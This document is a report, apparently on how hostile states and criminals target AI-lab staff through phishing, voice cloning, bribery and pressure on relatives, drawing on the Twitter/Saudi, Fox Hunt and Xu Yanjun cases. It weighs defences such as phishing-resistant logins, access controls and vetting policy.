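Listeners have less time to be critical during a phone call. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the real situation by staging scam calls within seven pairs of relatives or friends. The person who answered heard the other's cloned voice and saw the other's number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work best with a fake family emergency. Fourteen people are too few to give a meaningful success rate, but the study does suggest that doubting a frightened relative on the phone is harder than noticing a flaw in a recording.

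Even people who are good at spotting cloned voices would gain little from that skill if most urgent calls are genuine. Suppose that 1,000 lab employees each get an urgent call from a relative, and ten of the calls are fake. If the employees judged voices as well as Müller and Choong's players, they would suspect seven of the fake calls and about 355 of the 990 real ones. Only about 2 per cent of the suspected calls would be fake. If the employees hung up on all of them, they would cut off about 355 relatives in real trouble, and three fake calls would still get through.

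The employee needs a check that doesn't depend on the sound of the voice. They can hang up and call the relative back on a number they already have. This works even if the attacker has faked the caller ID, unless the attacker also controls the relative's phone. Participants in Sharevski's study favoured a codeword agreed within the family. A codeword works only if people remember to ask for it while they are frightened, so practising beforehand would help.

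To steal model weights, a caller using a cloned voice still has to get the employee to do something, such as open a file or read out the code that completes a login. What the caller can achieve therefore depends partly on how the company's logins work.

### Why training does less than a better login

Companies usually respond to phishing by teaching staff to recognise it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), a trial on about 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. Over eight months they sent ten mock phishing emails. Employees who clicked received one of several kinds of lesson or, in the comparison group, none. Employees who received training fell for later emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the comparison group. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees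 had taken the annual security course and how likely they were to click.

This is partly because most employees spent very little time on the lessons. But training also asks people to keep noticing small signs of deception among hundreds of ordinary emails, and AI is removing some of those signs, such as bad grammar. AI engineers may know more about computers than hospital staff and take the threat more seriously. But even if training worked several times better on engineers, some would still click, and an attacker may need only one. Training may still help by getting people to report suspicious messages quickly, so that the security team can warn everyone else.

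A phishing-resistant login protects employees even when they don't notice a phishing attempt. When someone registers a hardware key or passkey with a website, their device creates a pair of mathematically linked numbers for that site. The device keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge. The device signs the challenge with the secret number, and the site checks the signature with the other number.

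The device protects against phishing by tying each secret to a web address. The browser gives the device the address of the site requesting the login, and the device uses a secret only on the site it was made for. If an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the company's login page at an address that differs by one letter, the employee may not notice, but the device has no secret for that address and can't complete the login. The attacker can't relay a challenge from the real site either, because the signed reply includes the address the employee visited, and the real site would reject that reply.

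Login codes sent by text message or generated in an app lack this protection. If an employee types one into a fake page, the attacker can enter it on the real site a few seconds later. The employee can also read a code aloud to a caller who sounds like their sister, whereas a hardware key gives them no code to read out.

Logging in with a security key doesn't stop an attacker from stealing the session cookie afterwards, as happened at LastPass, and a malicious attachment can give an attacker control of the computer without a fake login page. Many services also let people who have lost their key recover the account by email or through a help desk, and an attacker who can't get past the key will try those next. An employee tricked into a friendly correspondence may also describe a training method without logging in to anything.

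AI can help defenders filter messages before anyone sees them. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails without wrongly flagging a legitimate one. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent. That rate would make the filter unusable for someone who gets a hundred emails a day.

### Two campaigns against AI specialists

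Proofpoint has described two real campaigns against people who work on AI. In May 2024 it found that a Chinese-speaking group had sent emails to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, the sender used a free email account and posed as someone having trouble with an AI tool. The attached file, which supposedly explained the problem, contained malware. The security company Cisco had found nearly identical malware in November 2023, in attacks on people in Central and East Asia.

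Staff at AI companies routinely answer users' complaints and open the files that explain them, so advice to ignore unexpected attachments would be hard to follow. A managed device that blocks unknown programs, or a separate system for opening strangers' files, would have been better protection. A phishing-resistant login would not have stopped the malware from running. Axios does not report whether anyone opened the attachment.

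The second campaign impersonated real people in the field. In February 2026 a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for comments on the military use of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July the group posed as a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist. It invited experts to join an AI policy panel that did not exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls. The group waited until later to send files containing malware or try to get the experts' passwords.

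Starting with a harmless message gives a filter little to detect, and someone who has already replied to a colleague's question is less likely to be suspicious of the next email. The group wrote to fewer than ten people at several organisations who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. Proofpoint concluded that the attackers were more interested in how the United States makes policy than in stealing technology. The choice of targets supports this view, since a think tank has no model weights. The campaign is still relevant to the labs because policy experts correspond with lab staff, and anyone who took over an expert's email account could write to those staff from a genuine address.

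Proofpoint linked the group to China based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. The choice of targets is fairly weak evidence, because other governments also want to know about American AI policy. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

Neither Axios nor Stan reports that the attackers used AI to write their emails or involved anyone's family. With fewer than ten targets in each campaign, the attackers would have had little need for AI. The campaigns show that attackers will put effort into emailing a few carefully chosen people who work in AI, and the 2024 experiment suggests that they could now do the same for thousands.

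### How attackers use AI to research people

Google can see some of this research because some attackers use its chatbot, Gemini, to do it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes state-backed groups using AI to study possible targets. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or story that would get the target to respond. A North Korean group known for posing as recruiters looked up technical jobs and salaries at security and defence companies. In a third case, an unidentified attacker used Gemini to look for email addresses and login details, and shortly afterwards Google saw phishing emails going to all the accounts the attacker had searched for. This case is the most useful evidence of the three because it connects the research to an actual attack.

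Google also warned that attackers were using AI to hold long, believable conversations and win a person's trust before sending anything harmful. This would once have required a fluent speaker with time for each target. Yet Google had not seen state-backed groups gain any capability that fundamentally changed the threat. It also reported no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracked in 2025. It did see private companies and researchers trying to copy its models' abilities by asking them very large numbers of questions, which requires no help from an employee.

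The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* adds two details that matter for staff at home. Attackers asked AI models to map the departments of large companies, including finance, internal security and human resources, so that they could write to people with access to sensitive systems. One attacker tried to find the exact make and model of the computer a high-value target used, and asked the AI model to find photographs of the target using it. Google said attackers often collect such details before preparing an attack on a particular machine. It did not identify the target or say whether the computer was personal.

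Google's reports are useful because the company can observe what attackers ask its models to do, which phishing victims never see. But Google sells security services, and its reports contain selected examples, with no count of how often attackers do such research or how often it leads to a successful attack. Google also sees much less of what attackers do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers.

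## Twitter, 2014 to 2015: employees recruited for Saudi Arabia

According to US prosecutors, a Saudi royal adviser cultivated two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 who could already see the information he wanted about people who criticised the Saudi royal family under false names. This included their email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. Unlike victims of phishing, the two employees allegedly knew they were helping him. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo. The other, Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia before prosecutors charged him.

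The evidence about Abouammo comes mainly from his trial. Two rulings reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) describe the trial at length. Most of what is known about Alzabarah comes from an affidavit by FBI agent Letitia Wu (2019), in *Criminal Complaint*. Wu had to show only probable cause, and Alzabarah has never answered the allegations in court.

| | Ahmad Abouammo | Ali Alzabarah |
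|---|---|---|
| Job | Managed partnerships with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa | Engineer who kept the site running |
| Accounts of interest | Looked up two that criticised the royal family | Allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts, including critics' |
| What he received | A watch and $300,000 | A job with the adviser's foundation after he fled |
| Legal outcome | Convicted on six of 11 counts; the Supreme Court later reversed on one | Charged but not tried |

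### From an office tour to a luxury watch

Abouammo's job was to get influential people to use Twitter and to help them when they had problems. Half of Twitter's users in his region were in Saudi Arabia, so the company wanted him to get on well with Saudi officials. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news presenter's account, or confirm that it belonged to the presenter. Twitter gave Abouammo the task, and he invited the firm to send him any other requests from the Saudi government.

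In May a business council asked whether some Saudi entrepreneurs could tour Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco, and Abouammo organised the visit. One of the visitors was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now the crown prince. Binasaker also headed the prince's charitable foundation, MiSK. On the day of the tour, he emailed Abouammo to ask about verifying the prince's account. This was also a normal request for someone in Abouammo's position to receive.

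That December, Binasaker travelled to London to meet Abouammo, who was there for a Twitter event. He gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell online for $42,000. They also discussed Mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that posted allegations of corruption in the royal family. A week later Abouammo looked up the email address behind the account.

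In January 2015 Binasaker began writing to Abouammo's personal email address as well as his work one. His first message to the personal address included a file accusing Mujtahidd of breaking Saudi law. The two men also used WhatsApp, whose encrypted messages Twitter could not see. By 24 February Abouammo had opened Mujtahidd's account details on seven days and looked up the email address of a second account, which Binasaker had reported for impersonating a Saudi official.

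Abouammo's job included handling impersonation complaints, so it is hard to say when legitimate help became a paid favour. He had been handling Binasaker's requests for six months by the time Binasaker asked about Mujtahidd. The clearest change came in London, where Binasaker gave him an expensive gift and showed an interest in a critic's account. Abouammo later told the FBI that he left Twitter partly because of "mounting pressure" from Saudi government contacts. He had good reason to present himself as reluctant, but if his account was true, he might have welcomed a way to report the pressure before he took the money.

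### Payments through a father's bank account

The courts later found that Abouammo had opened a bank account in Beirut in his father's name on 3 February 2015, though Wu had written that a close relative opened it. Ten days later Binasaker wired $100,000 to the account. Abouammo travelled to Lebanon that month and withdrew $15,000. He also made several transfers of about $10,000 to his American account, labelled "family fund". In July he transferred another $30,000, which he described as a down payment on an apartment.

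Abouammo had left Twitter in May, but in July Binasaker sent another $100,000 to the Beirut account and apologised for the delay. Abouammo replied by asking whether Binasaker needed anything from Twitter. In January 2016 Binasaker paid a third $100,000 into the American account of Abouammo's new consulting company.

At the trial, prosecutors argued that two of the transfers from Beirut were money laundering. Abouammo's lawyers replied that any laundering had ended when the money reached Lebanon, and that he had hidden nothing by moving it to an account in his own name. Judge Edward Chen disagreed, citing the father's name on the account, the "family fund" label and the small instalments as evidence that Abouammo wanted to avoid the suspicion that a direct payment from Binasaker would raise. The father may have contributed only his name, since he was not among the three men charged and the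 rulings treat the account as Abouammo's own.

An employer would have struggled to detect these payments. Even if Twitter could have checked Abouammo's American bank statements, it would have seen what looked like a family helping a son to buy a home. To trace the money to Binasaker, it would have had to ask where Abouammo's father got it, which few employees would accept. Financial checks also can't detect an insider who isn't paid, and the 2026 charges against an OpenAI engineer allege no such payments.

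### A second employee and "Father's matter"

Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen who came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship. Abouammo introduced him to Binasaker, and told the FBI in 2018 that he felt bad about the introduction. Abouammo's lawyers said he made it because he knew Alzabarah was looking for a job in Saudi Arabia.

According to Wu, a Saudi businessman called Ahmed Almutairi acted as go-between. He ran a social media company that worked for the royal family. In February 2015 he had dinner with Alzabarah and received his CV. In May Alzabarah flew from San Francisco to Washington for less than 12 hours to meet Binasaker, who was there with an official Saudi delegation. Alzabarah told his wife that the prince's office had asked him to come. Within a week he had begun looking up Twitter users.

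Wu did not allege that anyone paid Alzabarah while he worked at Twitter, but the FBI found notes in his Apple account about what he hoped to get. In one he wondered whether a government reward "applies to us", days after Saudi Arabia offered $1.9 million for information that would prevent terrorist attacks. In another, written in Saudi Arabia that July, he said he wanted a permanent position that would secure his and his family's future. He also wrote that "Father's matter is trivial", that he had expected help with it in return for "what we did for them", and that a phone call to the man in charge would solve it.

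Wu did not explain what the father's problem was or whether anyone solved it. She read the notes as referring to rewards for Twitter data, which seems the most natural reading, although no court has tested it. If she was right, the father benefited from the scheme and also gave Alzabarah a reason to continue with it. A favour like this is easy for an official to grant and leaves no payment for a bank or employer to find. Alzabarah might also have found it easier to justify than taking money for himself.

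### What Alzabarah looked up

Wu alleged that Alzabarah looked up more than 6,000 accounts between 21 May and 18 November 2015, including about 5,500 on 14 June alone. They included the accounts of Mujtahidd and a well-known critic with asylum in Canada. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests about the owners of at least 33 of the accounts. Governments can legally use these requests to ask for data when someone's life may be in danger. One of the accounts had posted pictures of a homemade bomb, so Saudi officials may have had genuine security reasons for their interest in some of them.

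The strongest evidence that he passed on data concerns four accounts that he accessed around midday on 6 June. About five hours later, Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his own email account. The note included the time of one user's latest login. That login came after Twitter had answered the police's request about the user, so the time could not have come from Twitter's answer. The police had made no request about two of the other users.

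Investigators found nothing like this for Abouammo. They never recovered his WhatsApp messages, and Chen acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that he had sent Binasaker the details he looked up. The evidence of a leak is therefore stronger against Alzabarah, who never faced trial.

### What happened to the users

The record contains little about what happened to most of these people. Someone appears to have broken into Mujtahidd's Twitter account in September 2015. Alzabarah had looked up the account on the day of the apparent break-in and the day before, but Wu did not allege that he had helped the hacker.

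The most serious report of harm came from a woman who testified at Abouammo's sentencing. Her brother, a Red Cross humanitarian worker in Saudi Arabia, had posted satire about the government on Twitter. She said the authorities detained him because of his Twitter account, held him in solitary confinement and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. He went to hospital with life-threatening injuries and has since disappeared. The appeal court repeated her testimony but did not link his arrest to a particular search by either employee. The case against Abouammo centred on two other accounts.

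### The verdict and the appeals

In August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo of conspiracy, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, one count of fraud, two of money laundering and one of falsifying a record. The fraud count included "honest services" fraud, which in this case meant taking bribes to betray his employer. The jury acquitted him of five other fraud counts, including those based on what Alzabarah and Almutairi had done.

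Abouammo's lawyers had argued that looking up accounts was part of his job, that the software showed contact details whether he wanted them or not, and that expensive gifts were normal in Saudi Arabia. They pointed out that a Twitter vice-president had accepted camel rides and a meal there. Chen replied that this was nothing like taking $200,000 through a foreign bank account. He thought the timing of the meetings, searches and payments gave the jury enough evidence of a bargain. But he called the conspiracy conviction "somewhat of a close call", because Abouammo might have introduced Alzabarah to the Saudis only to help Alzabarah find work.

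Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison. According to Dawn's *Ex-Twitter worker gets 3.5-year US prison term for spying for Saudi Arabia*, prosecutors had asked for just over seven years and his lawyers for no prison time, citing his health and family problems during his years at Twitter. The Justice Department (2022) announced that he would also forfeit $242,000, which equals the price of the watch plus two of the three payments.

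In December 2024 an appeal court upheld all of Abouammo's convictions but ordered a new sentence. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) explains that Judge Chen had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' losses. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a resentencing hearing for 26 June 2025, and he left prison that month.

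The Supreme Court then took up the conviction for falsifying a record. In October 2018, FBI agents from the San Francisco area had visited Abouammo at home in Seattle. He told them the watch was worth $500 and that Binasaker had paid him $100,000 for consulting after he left Twitter. He went upstairs to find an invoice and emailed it to them about half an hour later, but data in the file showed he had created it while they waited. Prosecutors tried him in San Francisco, arguing that the investigation he had tried to obstruct was based there.

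On 11 June 2026 the justices unanimously rejected that argument. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reports that they held prosecutors should have brought the charge in Seattle, where Abouammo made the invoice. The Supreme Court's *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026) reversed the appeal court's judgment and sent the case back to it. The decision was about where to hold the trial, and did not clear Abouammo of faking the invoice. The Star-Telegram noted that the ruling left his other convictions in place, including those for fraud and acting as a foreign agent.

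Alzabarah and Almutairi have not stood trial. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2019, Courthouse News reported that both were believed to be in Saudi Arabia and that the United States had issued warrants for their arrest.

### Where Twitter could have caught it

Twitter required employees to tell their manager and the head of human resources about any gift worth more than $100, and then return it. Al-Monitor (2022) reports that Abouammo's lawyer admitted his client had broken company rules by not reporting the watch and $100,000. Such a rule depends on the employee's honesty, so it works best before the employee has anything to hide. Twitter might have learned more by also asking staff to report when a government contact switched to personal email or asked about a critic. Abouammo could have reported Binasaker's interest in Mujtahidd without admitting to any wrongdoing.

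Restricting access to user data would have worked even if neither man had reported anything. Both could use an internal tool called Profile Viewer, which showed users' contact details. Twitter gave it to managers like Abouammo to help them assess complaints and verification requests, but they could only pass those requests on to other teams. Alzabarah's job did not involve individual accounts. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access, meaning he had kept a permission he no longer needed. Twitter could have removed that permission without disrupting its work, but Wu thought Alzabarah might also have searched Twitter's databases in bulk, and preventing that would have needed a separate restriction.

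Twitter also kept a log of who used Profile Viewer, which its investigators later used to reconstruct both men's searches. An automatic alert could have flagged Alzabarah on 14 June, when he opened thousands of users' accounts in a day, although his job as an engineer gave him no reason to open any. Twitter promoted him in November and did not confront him until 2 December. Abouammo's searches would have been harder to spot, because he opened one famous account a few times and other employees had looked at it too. To catch him, Twitter could have required staff to link every search to a specific complaint or request, and checked the searches that had none.

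When Twitter confronted Alzabarah, he said he had looked at the accounts out of curiosity. The company suspended him, took his laptop and escorted him from the building. FBI agents watched him that evening, but at about seven the next morning he boarded a flight with his wife and daughter. He resigned by email during the flight. Wu alleged that within a month he was working for Binasaker on a team that monitored and manipulated social media. Twitter was right to cut off his access at once, even though the confrontation warned him that he had been caught.

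Wu wrote that Twitter restricted access to user data after December 2015. But in a 2022 whistleblower complaint, quoted in the Supreme Court appendix, Peiter Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees had access to sensitive live systems and user data, and that the company barely monitored insider threats. Zatko became Twitter's head of security in 2020, so his complaint is weak evidence about 2015. If he was right, though, Twitter had restricted one tool and left employees many other ways to reach the same kind of data.

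## Operation Fox Hunt: pressure through relatives in another country

Alzabarah's notes suggest that he hoped Saudi officials would do his father a favour. Officials who can help a relative can usually harm one too. Between about 2016 and 2019, Chinese officials threatened the family of a former Wuhan city official in New Jersey to make him return to China and go to prison. They were working for Operation Fox Hunt, China's campaign to bring back people it accuses of crimes, often former officials or rich people suspected of corruption. The man was not a technology worker, and the officials were not seeking secrets from him.

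The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so Chinese prosecutors cannot rely on American courts to send a suspect back. In about 2015 China had Interpol, the international police organisation, issue notices naming the man and his wife as corruption suspects. Beijing says Fox Hunt is a lawful campaign against corruption, while Washington says it targets dissidents and opponents of President Xi Jinping, according to Newswav's *‘Operation Fox Hunt’*. The American jury in the later New Jersey case had to decide only whether the defendants had broken American law in pursuing the man, not whether he was corrupt.

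### A father's visit

The couple had kept their address out of public records. A New York resident called Zhu Yong hired Michael McMahon, a retired police sergeant working as a private investigator, to find them. McMahon collected details about the family from government databases, watched a relative's home in New Jersey, and reported to Zhu and Chinese officials.

In April 2017 a police officer and a prosecutor from Wuhan brought the man's father to the relative's home to persuade his son to come back. The father was 82, had recently had a brain haemorrhage, and was so frail that a doctor travelled with him. According to the Justice Department's *Private Investigator Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*, officials had forced the father to make the trip by threatening to jail the man's sister, who lived in China. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Three Defendants of Interstate Stalking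 of Chinese Nationals*, written two years earlier, places the threat during the visit.

The officials also learned from the visit where the son lived. Someone watched the relative's home through night-vision goggles, and McMahon followed either the son or the father from there (the two accounts differ) and gave the son's address to a Chinese operative. The son may well have expected his father to plead with him, but surveillance would have been harder to avoid because he could hardly refuse to see a sick parent who had flown in from China.

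The son stayed in the United States. In September 2018 Zheng Congying, a young man from Brooklyn, drove to the address with an accomplice, pounded on the door and tried to force it open. In a note they left there, they promised that the son's wife and children would be all right if he went back to China and spent ten years in prison, but he still did not go.

### Three convictions and a pardon

A jury in Brooklyn convicted three men in June 2023, and the judge sentenced them in 2025.

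| Defendant | Role | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Yong | Hired the investigator | Acting as an illegal Chinese agent, stalking, and conspiracy to do both | 24 months |
| Michael McMahon | Found the address | Acting as an illegal Chinese agent, stalking, and conspiracy to stalk | 18 months and an $11,000 fine; later pardoned |
| Zheng Congying | Left the note | Stalking and conspiracy to stalk | 16 months |

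Three other defendants pleaded guilty. Five more, including the police officer and the prosecutor who brought the father, were still fugitives in April 2025. American courts could punish the people who carried out the operation in New York and New Jersey, but not the officials who had threatened a woman in China.

President Trump pardoned McMahon in November 2025. McMahon had always said that he was "unwittingly used" and thought his client was a Chinese construction company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump pardons ex-NYPD officer who was convicted of helping China*. The White House agreed with him, said there had been undisclosed interviews, and alleged that witnesses had made up incidents, as Jaramillo and Waldenberg report in *Trump approves pardon for former NYPD officer convicted in Chinese government scheme*. The jury had acquitted McMahon of one charge, conspiring to act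 as a foreign agent, according to Tracy's *Trump pardons ex-NYPD cop convicted of acting as agent of China*.

But McMahon had emailed himself a newspaper article listing the couple among China's wanted fugitives, and had suggested parking outside the man's home to harass him. When his surveillance partner joked that the police might call about an abduction, he replied "Lol". Zhu may have misled McMahon at first, but it is hard to believe that he still thought this was ordinary detective work by the end. McMahon also deposited his fees, more than $19,000, in his son's bank account, which he had never done with another client's money. Prosecutors saw this as an attempt to hide the money's source, much as they did with the account in Abouammo's father's name.

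In another Fox Hunt case, the IRS, the US tax agency, reports that a defendant named An received 20 months in prison for his part in a scheme to force someone back to China. He also had to pay about $5 million, including $1.3 million in restitution to the target and his family. Such prosecutions may become rarer. According to FBC News, Attorney General Pam Bondi said in February 2025 that prosecutors would bring criminal charges under foreign-influence laws only for conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". Threatening an employee's mother to obtain model weights would probably still qualify, but stalking a family to frighten them might not.

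### How pressure on a lab employee might differ

An employee who can reach a frontier model's weights might be worth more to a state than a former city official, and would find the demand easier to meet. To comply, the man in New Jersey had to give up ten years of freedom, and everyone he knew would have noticed that he was gone, whereas an employee could secretly describe a training method in an evening.

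Threatening an employee also carries a risk that hardly existed in New Jersey. The man there already knew that the Chinese government was pursuing him, so officials lost little by threatening him. An employee who had noticed nothing before the first threat might go straight to the employer or the FBI, and the attacker would lose a possible source and expose whoever made contact. An intelligence service that hopes for years of help therefore has good reason to try friendship or flattery first. The New Jersey case proves that Chinese officials were willing to use a sick man and his daughter to apply pressure, but nobody in it was after technology, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they would do the same to an engineer.

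China has extended its limits on foreign travel by AI specialists to their relatives, who now need approval before leaving the country, according to Antipov's *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома* (September 2026). These rules are meant to keep talent in China and are not evidence of threats against people who work for American labs.

### Xu Yanjun and the trip home

Xu Yanjun was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for foreign intelligence. He took a gentler approach to an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio. Xu wanted GE's method of making jet-engine fan parts from light composite materials. From 2013, he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China and paid them a fee plus travel costs. Xu often used a false name and posed as an official of a provincial science association.

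The GE engineer had left China in 2003 to study in the United States. In March 2017 a man from a university in Nanjing contacted him on LinkedIn and invited him to speak there. The engineer described his reasons for accepting in The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023). He had grown up poor in a small village and once hoped to become a professor, so he felt honoured. The free trip would also let him go to a family wedding and a college reunion. He did not ask GE for permission to give the talk, which he knew it would refuse.

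*United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeal court's ruling, records that the engineer warned his hosts that he could not share GE's proprietary information. But before he left, he copied five export-controlled GE training files to his personal computer without permission. He told The New York Times that he had wanted them to save time preparing the talk. In Nanjing, his host introduced Xu to him under the false name. When a student asked for details of a GE design, the engineer declined. He flew home with $3,500 for his expenses and the talk, and an open invitation to return.

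Carrying the files to China was dangerous even if he never meant to show them to anyone. Xu's colleagues hacked or copied computers that other visitors had left in their hotel rooms when they went to dinner with their hosts, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

The engineer's ties to China made him vulnerable even though nobody is known to have threatened his family. They made the invitation attractive, gave him a natural reason to travel, and led him to keep the trip secret from GE. By the time the engineer got home, Xu could have used the undeclared trip, the money and the copied files as leverage against him.

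Xu never got that far. The FBI interviewed the engineer in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him. The FBI then controlled his correspondence with Xu. Xu asked for design information in January 2018 and for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer in February. He later asked the engineer to bring the computer to a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April when he arrived for the meeting with $7,000 in cash. Investigators also found photographs of the engineer and his family. Davis did not explain why Xu had them, and they are not enough to show that he planned a threat.

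A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence a year later. President Biden cut the sentence short in November 2024, citing the national interest in *Executive Grant of Clemency*. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* explains that this was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China. The Associated Press (2024) adds that Beijing said the United States also handed over an unnamed person wanted for crimes in China. If so, China secured that suspect's return through diplomacy, after the stalking in New Jersey had failed to bring back a different suspect.

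Xu usually, but not always, targeted people with connections to China. In 2013 he had an insider at a French aerospace company's Chinese plant put malware on the work computer of a French colleague who often visited the plant. An employer that watched only staff of Chinese origin would have overlooked this colleague.

### American spies and their relatives, 1947 to 2015

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which studies vetting for the US military, has built a database of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to compare 209 people by when they began spying. Nearly all had been convicted of espionage or a related offence, and the rest had died, fled or avoided trial despite clear evidence against them. The table shows how many had ties abroad and how many acted at least partly from each motive, so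 one person can be counted under several motives.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Known relatives abroad | 36 | 18 | 31 | 85 |
| Known acquaintances or business contacts abroad | 12 | 14 | 39 | 65 |
| Money | 41 | 58 | 37 | 136 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 17 | 18 | 30 | 65 |
| Grievance, usually about work | 17 | 22 | 20 | 59 |
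| Wish to please someone | 6 | 12 | 22 | 40 |
| Coercion | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

About 41 per cent of the spies had known relatives abroad, but only 5 per cent acted even partly under coercion. Coercion was the main motive for five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. Money played a part for 65 per cent and grievance for 28 per cent.

Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could threaten people whose families were trapped there until the Iron Curtain fell. Blackmailers also lost a hold over gay Americans as society became more accepting. The first reason doesn't apply to China, where the government still has power over the relatives of people who have left. Yet coercion played a part in only two of the 67 cases of Americans who began spying after 1990, even though they passed or offered information to recipients in Asia more often than in any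 other region.

Probably few of these spies were coerced and hid it, because a defendant who had acted under threat would have had a strong reason to tell the judge. But the study doesn't include people who gave in and were never caught. It also covers only American citizens, so it leaves out the foreign nationals on the labs' staff, who are more likely to have close family abroad.

The figure for relatives is the share of spies who had relatives abroad, not the chance that someone with relatives abroad will spy. To find out whether such relatives increase the risk, Herbig would have needed a comparison group of loyal people with similar access. The share with relatives abroad is probably lower among people with security clearances, since the vetting rules treat foreign ties as a concern. But investigators may look harder at people with family abroad and so catch more of them.

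When relatives did play a part, they may have been a source of sympathy more than of fear. Among those who began after 1990, 30 were partly loyal to another country or cause, and 13 of those 30 were born in the United States. Herbig therefore warned against attributing the rise in divided loyalties to naturalised citizens alone. Relatives also did little of the recruiting. Of the 27 people in this group whom someone else recruited, family recruited three, friends recruited eight and a foreign intelligence service recruited 16.

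### The dispute over staff with family in China

The case for stricter vetting begins with the number of people who might be exposed. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The count includes universities as well as companies and does not show who still has family in China, though many of these researchers presumably do. A threat to a parent could work even on a loyal researcher with no sympathy for the Chinese government.

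Supporters can also point to *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), which identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 (60 per cent) were born abroad, although immigrants make up only about a seventh of the population. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was 90 per cent certain that Chinese spies worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. That is one person's estimate, and it does not indicate which employees to suspect.

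In response, opponents cite the record of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to prosecute economic spying for China, and Xu was convicted during those years. But prosecutors also charged academics with hiding links to Chinese institutions, without accusing them of passing on secrets, and several of these cases collapsed. A judge acquitted a University of Tennessee engineer in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor in January 2022. When the department ended the programme, it denied that bias had influenced its decisions but accepted that grouping the cases by country had created a harmful impression.

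Suspicion of one person can quickly spread to a whole group. After the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, Sexton published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* Its summary called the engineer a spy, although the charges were unproven and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. An accusation against one foreign worker does not justify asking that question about foreign workers in general.

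A higher risk within a group does not justify excluding everyone in it. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, of whom 600 have close family in China. Suppose also that six employees are spies, four of them among the 600. An employee with close family in China is then almost five times as likely to be a spy as a colleague without family there. Yet if the lab dismissed all 600, it would lose 596 loyal people and still employ two spies.

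A lab that drove away its Chinese-born researchers would also lose what they know, and some of that knowledge might go to competitors without any spying. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster CNA, describes how visa limits, security reviews and scrutiny of travel now affect where researchers choose to live. Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, expected famous scientists to keep moving between countries but students and mid-career engineers to do so less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the know-how that people carry with them. RAND's 2026 study dealt with protecting this kind of knowledge. It is much harder to establish how many researchers have left because of suspicion, since people move for many reasons.

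Chinese origin is also a poor guide to who might be working for someone else. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, lists Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors alongside China as sources of the threat. If Twitter had been watching only for Chinese connections, it would have missed the Saudi official who approached its staff.

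A hostile government can put pressure on a lab employee through a relative within its reach, and a lab would be foolish to ignore that risk. But the employee may be the first to learn of an approach, and will be less likely to report it if they could lose their job for doing so. Vetting that makes employees afraid to say a parent has been threatened could therefore increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

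### Protecting staff without sorting them by origin

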